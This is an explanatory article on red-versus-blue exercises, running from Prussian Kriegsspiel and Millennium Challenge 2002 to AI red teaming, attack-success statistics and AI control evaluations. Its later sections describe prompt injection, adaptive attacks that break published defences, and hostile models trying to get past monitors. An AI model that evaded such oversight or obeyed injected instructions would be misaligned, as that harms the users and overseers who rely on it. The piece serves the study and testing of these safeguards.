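# Red Team Versus Blue Team Games for Testing AI Control and Security, and the Move from Human to AI Players

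## What is a red team versus blue team game?

A red team versus blue team game is an exercise in which a red team plays the adversary and tries to make a system fail, while a blue team builds or runs the system's defence. The aim is to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The system can be a war plan, a company's computer network or the checks around an AI model. A third group, the white team, sets the rules, runs the environment and judges the result. Military writers also call this group the white cell, control or the umpires. The colours come from military maps, on which blue marks friendly forces and red marks the enemy.

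A game, unlike a drill, has a thinking opponent. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, counts an air combat exercise with an aggressor force as a wargame, but not an exercise in moving troops and equipment. William McCarty Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Sullivan (2024), who led the enemy side in nine US military wargames, quotes that line with approval in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*.

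### What the rules have to settle

Suppose a hospital wants to test its network this way. Before anyone attacks, the white team has to settle six things.

- The goal. Red might have to copy patient records, or only reach the server that holds them. Blue needs a goal as well, such as keeping appointments running throughout.
- The scope, meaning the systems and actions that the rules allow a player to touch or use. Red may or may not telephone staff and pose as the IT department.
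- Information. Red can start with a full network diagram or with nothing but the hospital's name. Blue may know the date of the attack, or not know that a test is under way at all.
- The budget: people, days, tools, money, and sometimes the number of attempts.
- The order of moves. Blue can fix its defence first and leave it alone while Red works, or both can act at once, or they can take turns, with Blue repairing and Red trying again.
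- How to judge a win. Software can check whether Red holds a particular file. Whether Blue handled the incident well usually takes a human judge.

Organisers often hold the game on a range, an isolated network or software environment where Red can break things without harming real people, such as hospital patients. The choice of environment, the time limit, the size of Red's team and what Red knows beforehand can each decide the result. For example, a network that withstands three outsiders for two days may be breached within an hour by someone who has a diagram of it.

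### From Kriegsspiel to the US joint experiments

The modern form of the game began in Prussia in 1811, when Baron von Reisswitz, a war counsellor at Breslau, made a table model of real terrain and used blocks as units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who updated the table, decided the results of any fighting and told each side only what it would have known at that point in a real battle. The umpire looked up the likely losses for the range and terrain, then rolled dice for the exact figure. The game therefore had hidden information, a neutral judge and an element of luck from the start. In 1824 Reisswitz's son moved the game, called *Kriegsspiel*, onto ordinary topographical maps, and the Prussian chief of staff soon ordered every garrison to play.

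Helmuth von Moltke, a later chief of staff, used it to test actual war plans. According to Caffrey, Moltke took the War College's students to a likely invasion route and asked for their plans, starting with the most junior student so that nobody would simply agree with a superior. Once they had settled on a plan, they played it out, with the most senior general present after Moltke commanding the invaders. If a plan held up against the army's best strategists, it would probably work against the enemy's too.

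The umpire turned out to be the weak point. In the 1870s German officers grew tired of the slow rulebook and let experienced veterans judge the outcomes instead, a version known as free *Kriegsspiel*. This was quicker and, at first, probably more accurate. But after the veterans retired, their successors found it hard to rule against players who outranked them. Kaiser Wilhelm II attended every one of these exercises, and his side always won. He announced his plan before anyone else could speak, and everyone wanted to be on his team.

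RAND, a research corporation funded by the US Air Force, added politics to the game in the 1950s. Its mathematicians and its social scientists each built a "Cold War Game", and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history in the *Texas National Security Review*, compares the two. The mathematicians reduced international politics to quantities that game theory could handle, while the social scientists had people play out a crisis in realistic detail. Players of the mathematicians' version used nuclear weapons several times. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The version that spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department was the social scientists', in which players never used nuclear weapons.

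The article attributes this to the realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, because one RAND veteran recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as everyone else once they had to play. But the two games had different players as well as different rules, so the comparison can't show that realism was the cause. It does show that two games about the same conflict can produce opposite results.

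By the end of the twentieth century, parts of the US military wanted a red team at every stage of developing new ideas. In *Red Teaming*, Sandoz (2001) describes the first joint experiment of US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for testing how the services would fight together. The experiment was set in about 2015 and dealt with finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. Sandoz led the red team, which designed a future enemy's missile force and looked for ways to counter the American concept. He wanted an opponent who adapts rather than follows a script, and he warned that large institutions tend not to tolerate surprise. In 2002 the same command ran a much larger experiment.

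### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known case of organisers overruling a successful red team. Congress had ordered the experiment, which cost $250 million and took two years to prepare. Zenko (2015) gives the fullest account in *Millennium Challenge*, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials. About 13,500 service members took part, in the field or at simulation sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the purpose as assessing whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. Such operations were meant to use better information and closely networked forces so that the United States could finish a war fast.

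The scenario was set in 2007, in and around the Persian Gulf. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had picked Van Riper because he was devious. Gary Luck, a retired general, ran the white cell. Kernan told reporters beforehand that the exercise would be free play and that Red could win.

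Blue opened with an ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. Van Riper had noted Washington's new policy of pre-emptive war, had tried twice to open talks, and had watched a second group of amphibious ships enter the Gulf, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and rammed the fleet with speedboats full of explosives. Van Riper estimated that the battle lasted five, maybe ten minutes. Nobody disputes that the fleet was sunk, and Bell said that Red had "sunk my damn navy", but the exact toll is uncertain. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, while OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* describes a fleet of only 16.

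By then, real paratroopers, ships and vehicles were waiting at bases across the United States for a landing that had to happen within a 36-hour window. Kernan told the white cell to refloat the fleet.

Two first-hand sources from opposite sides describe what happened next. Van Riper wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) before the exercise had ended. The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a request described in the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The command gave its defence at a press conference that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

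Van Riper's report describes how the opponent, Red, gradually lost its freedom. The white cell ruled that the first strike had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It reached this ruling by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night. However, by 29 July, after three versions in three days, the orders that Van Riper reproduces allowed Blue but not Red to start a fight at night.

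From that day the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air defence radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and if the strikes failed, the controllers would turn the radars off. Red could not use its chemical weapons. When Blue found it lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

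Van Riper called the test a sham. The command admitted in its final report, in a passage Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, blames the way the exercise was organised, because the people who had invented the concepts oversaw the red, blue and white cells and also wrote the analysis. Anderson, who served on the red team, and Dilegge say that the command restored the fleet several times and took away some of Red's capabilities each time, whereas Zenko mentions only one refloating.

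Kernan replied that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for a contest. The aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing zone, a real force would have waited or gone somewhere else, but the exercise force could do neither. Kernan also blamed the simulation for the sinking. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to match, so a fleet that would normally fight from over the horizon was visible from shore. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the blog Naval Gazing that is critical of Van Riper, adds that an early Red victory followed by a reset is fairly common in exercises.

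The software excuse has some merit, though less than Kernan gave it. After a fault was found in how Blue's ships handled air-launched missiles, the retired naval officer who had scored the attack for Red's report removed every hit from those missiles and recalculated. One more ship survived. His recalculation did not test the effect of the fleet's closeness to shore, which could matter much more. But Naval Gazing, which otherwise sides with Kernan here, points out that the official report does not give the software faults as the cause of the loss. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, said at the same press conference that the command's new intelligence method should have warned Blue's staff of the attack and had "obviously" failed.

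Refloating the fleet seems easy to defend, because thousands of people were waiting and Bell's team used the second chance to fend off Red's later attacks. But once the controllers were writing Red's moves, a Blue success could no longer show that the concepts worked against an enemy trying to beat them. It would have been honest to treat the first battle as the test and the landings as a rehearsal. Instead, according to Anderson and Dilegge, the deputy commander announced that the concepts were validated. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, reported in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that most participants judged the exercise a success. Kernan was more careful, and said that one of the central concepts was not ready.

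Bell, the losing commander, seems to have learned the most. He called the defeat a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

### Into computer security

Computer security specialists adopted the method from the military. In the early 1970s the US Air Force and other agencies sent "tiger teams" to break into time-sharing computers, which many people used at once, to see whether one user could reach another's secrets. The teams usually got in. They also found, as testers still do, that repairing the holes one team finds reveals little about the holes the next team will find. In 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team played foreign hackers and broke into US Defense Department networks with publicly available tools. Large companies now employ their own red and blue teams.

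The most common format is the penetration test. A client hires testers, agrees on a scope with them, and receives a list of flaws after some days or weeks. The client's defenders may know about the test or take no part in it. Some firms also commission longer attacks without telling their own security staff, to see whether anyone notices.

Capture the flag (CTF) is the sporting version of these games. Players prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In a puzzle or "jeopardy-style" CTF, the organisers publish separate challenges, such as a flawed program or a badly encrypted message, and award points for each flag. Teams race each other to find the flags, but no team plays defence.

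In an attack/defence CTF, every team both attacks and defends. Each team receives the same set of flawed services and has to keep its own copy running while attacking the others' copies. Each round, the organisers' software plants new flags and checks that the services still work. Teams gain points for flags they steal, and their score suffers when others steal theirs or when a service stops. A hasty repair that breaks a service can therefore hurt a team's score as much as the attack would have. In 2016 the US research agency DARPA ran a contest of this kind with only machines as players.

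Live defence exercises again assign attack and defence to separate teams. In Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs each year, national blue teams protect the networks of an invented country against a common red team. They earn points for their defence and for writing incident reports and handling legal questions and the press. In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams of students take over a small company's network, usually in poor condition, while volunteer professionals attack it. The students must keep services such as email and the web shop running and complete office tasks that the organisers send during the attacks, but they may not attack in return. AI agents, language models that use tools and take many steps with little human direction, have begun to enter this competition too.

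| Format | What a good result shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | These testers found few flaws in the time they had | Whether defenders would notice an attack and respond, unless the test is secret |
| Puzzle CTF | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws in a fixed target | Defence, stealth, and coping with an opponent who reacts |
| Attack/defence CTF | Skill at attack and repair together, under time pressure | Large, messy networks with ordinary users |
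| Locked Shields, CCDC | Keeping an organisation working during an attack | The blue team's own ability to attack |

### Two meanings of "red teaming"

The term "red teaming" was ambiguous well before anyone applied it to AI. Sandoz noted in 2001 that most people used it to mean playing devil's advocate, or looking for flaws in an idea, whereas he meant acting out the enemy. Cash made the same distinction at the 2002 press conference and complained that Van Riper's report conflated the two. To Cash, an opposing force fights you, while a red team attacks your concept from the day someone starts writing it. The critical sense is still in use. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, wants the US Army to put trained red teams into planning staffs down to battalion level, mainly to question assumptions.

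AI companies adopted the term "red teaming" in the early 2020s for something closer to a penetration test. People write prompts intended to make a model produce what it should refuse to, such as instructions for a weapon or someone's private data. The developer collects the prompts that work, then retrains the model or adds filters. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns testing chatbots from several companies. AI models now write many of these prompts, which is called automated red teaming. Often no blue team takes part, and the defences the developer built beforehand stay unchanged until the testing ends.

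Attacking a fixed target is a useful test, but it differs from a red team versus blue team game. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate measures how well particular attackers did in the time they had against a target that didn't change. It doesn't show how soon a defender would have noticed the pattern and blocked the account, or whether the fix would withstand a second attack.

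One-sided probing also doesn't penalise defences that make the system less useful. Students at CCDC who unplug the server to protect it lose the points for keeping it up. But a chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score from its red team, so the developer has to measure helpfulness separately. Research on AI control studies safety measures meant to hold even if the AI system is working against its overseers. It has returned to two-sided games, in which a blue team designs the oversight and a red team plays the AI trying to get past it.

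## What does the result of a game prove?

A single successful attack by the red team proves that the system has a flaw. If every attack fails, the game shows only that these attackers, with this budget and under these rules, didn't find a way in. Failed attacks can prove that a system is secure only if the red team has tried every possible attack. A red team could try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock, but it couldn't try every email that strangers might send to an AI assistant.

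Fernando Irarrázaval tested such an assistant in 2026 by giving it secrets and inviting the public to extract them by email. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent obeys them. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got a secret. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend his account. Willison took the result as a sign that AI companies' training against such attacks is working, but added that 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

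Results for the same model in other settings support that caution. Irarrázaval's assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of this model, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A customer could have learned very little about the second setting from a blue win in the first.

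A red win also needs checking, to confirm that the attack reached its goal and that the flaw is in the system rather than the exercise. Kernan, for example, blamed the simulation for the loss of the fleet in Millennium Challenge. A single break also doesn't show how common such flaws are or how much effort they take to find. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attackers in one public contest broke each of 13 leading models at least once. That proves all 13 had flaws, but a buyer choosing between them needs to know how often the attacks worked.

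### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 attempts it is 98%. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 will therefore usually lose to an attacker who can try a few hundred times, which is easy with software.

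The same formula gives an upper bound on Red's success rate after a run of failures. If Red has made 600 independent attempts without success, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual "95% upper bound" is the rate at which 600 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^600 = 0.05 gives about 0.5%, and dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives nearly the same answer. Anthropic's 200 failures give a bound of 1.5%, and Irarrázaval's 6,000 would give 0.05%, or one in 2,000, if they were independent.

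These bounds offer limited reassurance because a real attacker may get many more attempts than Red did. If the true success rate were 0.1% per attempt, Red would have a 55% chance of failing 600 times in a row, but an attacker with 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Blue would have to stop three million attempts in a row.

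### Why real attempts break the arithmetic

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts, close to the actual result, but 99% with 100.

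One likely reason is that an average rate mixes easy and hard cases. Imagine that an attack never works in half of all situations and works 10% of the time in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%. Ten attempts bring success in about 33% of situations, much as in Gray Swan's test, but even a hundred can't bring success in more than 50%, because the attack never works in the other half. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a similar plateau in an earlier experiment. CAISI staff tried to make an agent carry out five harmful or unwanted tasks, and repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked.

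So the first formula can exaggerate what an attacker gains by repetition. The upper bound has the opposite error and makes Blue look safer than it is. Suppose that 30 people made those 600 failed attempts, each rewording one idea 20 times. If rewording a bad idea doesn't make it work, the 600 attempts are closer to 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 10%, not 0.5%. Many of Irarrázaval's 2,000 participants probably tried the same well-known tricks, so one in 2,000 is too optimistic as well.

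Attackers can adapt, but both calculations assume that the chance of success stays the same. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on the 600th attempt than on the first. Once somebody finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so later attempts may nearly always succeed, which a count of past failures can't predict.

A blue team win is stronger evidence that the defenses work when the red team tried a variety of attacks and there is separate evidence that it was skilled. The best evidence of skill is that the same people broke comparable systems under the same rules.

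### What an attack success rate measures

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish red teaming as an "existence proof", which only has to find examples, from red teaming as measurement. They argue that, when red teaming is used for measurement, many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

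Results are hard to compare partly because researchers often count the goals Red achieves, such as getting an answer to a particular harmful request, but differ on how many attempts Red gets at each goal. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older attack. But they sampled 392 answers per request for their own attack and scored the one that looked most harmful, while the older attack got a single answer, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

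Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They gave Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 160 unmodified requests and drew 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the success that seemed to come from clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

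The requests used in a test may be harmless. Chu and colleagues included ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, and reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten with OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline requests and two that were plainly allowed.

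Then there is the judge, usually another AI model, which decides whether each answer counts as a success. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look much worse. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both systems. On the first, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems.

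Judge errors matter most when the defence is good. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and mistakes 5% of failures for successes will report a success rate of nearly 6%, and about 85% of the successes it reports will be false. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), five AI models judged the same 6,840 apparent successes. Four of them each rated between 58% and 67% as harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% as harmful.

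Even an accurate average success rate can mislead about risk, because some attacks do more harm than others. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than the average of 57%, but a company still has more reason to worry about it than about the email.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to measure a success rate is to run the same fixed list of attacks against every system, which anyone can repeat. But the attacks on the list worked against older systems. Developers train their models to resist them, and published lists end up in training data. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how fixed AI benchmarks in general may, over time, stop separating good systems from bad ones. A falling attack success rate can then reflect training on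 the listed attacks rather than systems that are harder to break.

CAISI measured how much a test's result can depend on the attacks used. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest attack in an existing public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on another, so that they couldn't simply fit the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

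Published defences also often fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On newer models, Franco found that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time and the strongest adaptive attacks about 5% to 9%. The newest of the three Anthropic models tested was the least robust, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

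Adaptive tests also have drawbacks. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. That makes sense for testing a claim of robustness, but a small company facing weak attackers might reasonably pay for a defence that makes attacks a hundred times more expensive. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their results for different defences aren't necessarily comparable, since each defence faced its own tests. An adaptive result also depends on the attacker's skill, which is hard to hold constant from one year to the next.

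Fixed tests are still useful for catching a system that has become worse, but as in games, a red win proves more than a blue win. A system that falls to attacks that have been public for two years certainly has a weakness, but resisting them mainly shows that its designers knew about those attacks. One compromise is to update the list of attacks regularly. Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark quarterly with attacks from recurring competitions, and it keeps part of the data private.

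### Rating the players

When many red and blue teams play each other, organisers usually want a ranking. Counting wins is unfair if some teams had weaker opponents. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each team a positive number for strength. If team A has strength a and team B has strength b, A beats B with probability a / (a + b), so a team of strength 3 should beat a team of strength 1 three times in four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, usually counting a draw as half a win.

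The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same model in points. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark in which things built by AI models compete with each other, uses the common version, where R stands for a player's rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R of A − R of B) / 400))

Suppose a red team has 1,600 points and a blue team has 1,500. Red's lead of 100, divided by 400, is 0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, Red's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1. Adding leads multiplies the odds, so a lead of 200 gives about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. The model can therefore predict a match between two teams that have never met, provided they have played some of the same opponents.

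Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any predictions, and a rating of 1,600 in one competition isn't comparable to 1,600 in another. A blue team can therefore rank first because the red teams were weak.

Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, use the model to rank language models across ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. They give each game equal weight so that quick games don't dominate the ranking. If moving first matters in a game, they can replay a match with the sides swapped. Once they are more than 95% confident which of two language models is better at a game, they schedule fewer matches between them. This saved about 62% of matches, which would help with red versus blue games that take days to run.

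The weak point is the assumption that a single number can describe skill. Imagine two red teams, one good at deceiving staff and the other at exploiting software. One blue team has well-trained staff and old software, and the other has the reverse. Red's chances might be:

| | Blue X: trained staff, old software | Blue Y: untrained staff, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Red A: deceives staff | 10% | 90% |
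| Red B: exploits software | 90% | 10% |

If every pair plays equally often, all four teams win half their matches and get the same rating. The model then gives each side a 50% chance in every match, which is always wrong by 40 percentage points. Red A's rating also depends on which teams enter, so it would rise if more teams like Blue Y signed up, even if Red A hadn't improved.

Rock-paper-scissors is the textbook example of a cycle, since each choice beats one and loses to another. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) reports that real games tend to mix such cycles with ordinary differences in skill. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, given enough games, Elo produces stable ratings even when its assumptions are false. Stable ratings are therefore not evidence that the assumptions hold, and organisers have to compare Elo's predictions with actual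 results for each pair of players.

Separate ratings for each game can reveal weaknesses that an overall rating hides. Plomecka and colleagues publish both, and asked 15 researchers to score how much each game depends on six abilities, such as planning or understanding other minds. Separate ratings matter more in security than in chess because attackers choose where to strike. A blue team with an excellent average rating is still vulnerable to an attacker who phones its untrained staff.

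### How instructions shape what Red finds

Even a careful measurement covers only what Red was looking for, and organisers largely decide that when they write the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. In psychology, the framing effect is the finding that people answer the same question differently depending on its wording.

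A review of 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. The others are the participants' expertise, the target, the permitted behaviour, the division of roles, how success is judged, the report format, limits on time and attempts, whether participants work at the same time, and incentives. Some organisers simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm may therefore have almost nothing in common.

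For the second part, Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation with an AI model as the attacker. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set to cover physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail, from the broad area down to one specific harm. This gave 45 sets. The attacker, a small open model called GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. The attack procedure and the judge stayed the same throughout. Removing responses that had failed for technical reasons left 20,812 results.

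| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / in between / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The results differed by kind of harm, which the first row does not show. More specific instructions lowered the success rate of attacks from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of specificity, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. The kind of harm the organisers asked for mattered nearly as much as the model they tested. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the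 odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to a different model typically changed them by a factor of 1.31.

They conclude from this that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". For example, Irarrázaval asked people to extract secrets from the assistant. Their failure doesn't show whether an email could have made it delete its owner's files.

That conclusion would hold even without the experiment, and it is more secure than some of the detailed findings. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but they didn't vary examples and definitions separately from the five original texts. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing texts that also differ in many other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. The result for length is also uncertain because their statistical model allows for differences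 between the original texts, kinds of harm and targets, but not between the 45 instruction sets. It counts 100 attacks based on one instruction set as 100 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of length, which is the independence problem again. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only judge of whether attacks succeeded, and it was much stricter than the other four models in Franco's study. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. Success rates were higher with the stronger attacker and lower against the stronger target.

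The study can't show how people would respond. The five original texts were written for human red-teamers, but only AI models followed them in the experiment. A person can ask the organisers what they meant, get bored, ignore the instructions, or draw on years of professional experience. The simulation held expertise fixed and had no equivalent of prize money. The attacker's first attempts also failed, so an automatic procedure had to refine them. Different instructions might matter more or less to someone who refines attacks by hand. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

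They recommend that anyone who reports an attack success rate also publish the instructions behind it. If the full text could help real attackers, describing the instructions along the 13 dimensions would at least let readers judge which results are comparable.

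## How is the game used to test AI control?

Most AI safety work tries to give models good aims. AI control plans for the case where that has failed.

Firms take a similar view of their staff. A bank tries to hire honest cashiers, but it also limits what one cashier can do alone and has someone else check the books. To test these safeguards, the bank can ask a trusted employee to try to move money out of an account, and see whether anyone notices. It can't just wait for a real thief, because most cashiers are honest, the first theft could be expensive, and a skilled thief might never show up in the records.

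AI developers have the same problem. Models that work against their overseers may be rare or may not exist yet, and a model that behaves well may be harmless or may be waiting for a chance to act against them. So a red team plays the hostile model. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced this kind of test in *AI Control* (2023).

The comparison with a bank is imperfect. Banks know roughly how often cashiers steal, and cashiers fear prison, but nobody has such figures for AI models or knows what would deter one. Developers can, however, run the same model on the same task thousands of times. Most of the method's problems arise because a person can closely imitate a dishonest cashier but not an AI model.

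### How a control game works

The blue team decides what the model may do, who or what checks its work, and what happens when something looks wrong. The red team decides what a hostile model would do in that position. This team can be people, an AI model instructed to attack, or both. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) describes the standard version, in which researchers instruct a model to attempt attacks and measure how often a monitor catches it before an attack succeeds. A monitor is a second AI model that flags or blocks an agent's actions when they look dangerous.

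Red normally moves last and knows how the safeguards work. This puts Blue at a disadvantage, but it is realistic because a developer may leave the same safeguards in place for months, and a model working inside the company might learn about them. If Blue moved last, it could block the attacks it had just seen, so a good score would be little evidence that it could stop new ones.

Red wins if it causes the agreed harm before Blue stops it. If an agent copies secret files and sends them outside the organization, Blue loses even if it notices an hour later. For slower kinds of harm, such as tampering with a long research project, Blue may only need to notice within a week.

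Repeated attempts have a different meaning here than in a public contest, where a failed attack usually costs the attacker nothing. A developer who catches a model attacking can shut it down. If Blue catches each attempt with probability q, attempts are independent and every attempt that Blue misses succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks before the first catch is

(1 − q) / q

With q at 90%, that is about 0.11 attacks, and with q at 50% it is one. The formula assumes that the developer stops after the first catch instead of dismissing it as a glitch and carrying on. It also assumes that a model attacks at random moments. A real model might attack when it is less likely to be caught, in which case an average catch rate overstates Blue's performance.

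Organisers score usefulness together with safety, so that Blue can't win by blocking everything. They can count, for example, how many ordinary tasks the model still completes and how much staff time the checks take. If agents carry out 10,000 honest tasks a day and staff can review 100, a strict monitor that catches 95% of attacks but flags 5% of honest tasks would produce 500 reviews a day, 400 more than staff can handle. A looser setting that catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of honest tasks would produce only 100. A fair comparison fixes the amount of review, or the amount of useful work, and measures which safeguards stop the most attacks.

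### Can a red team stand in for the model?

The method depends on the red team being at least as capable and well informed as the model it represents. If it is, Red's success rate should be an upper limit on the model's. *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* defines this requirement by results, requiring Red to produce at least as high a probability of failure as the real deployment would. The limit applies only to what happens if the model attacks. Control games assume that it does, so they don't measure how likely an attack is.

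If Red is too weak, the safeguards look stronger than they are. *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* argues that current red-teaming methods are too weak in this sense. A human team may have three weeks, whereas a model may run as thousands of copies for months. An AI model told to attack may refuse, or try only half-heartedly, because its training discourages harm.

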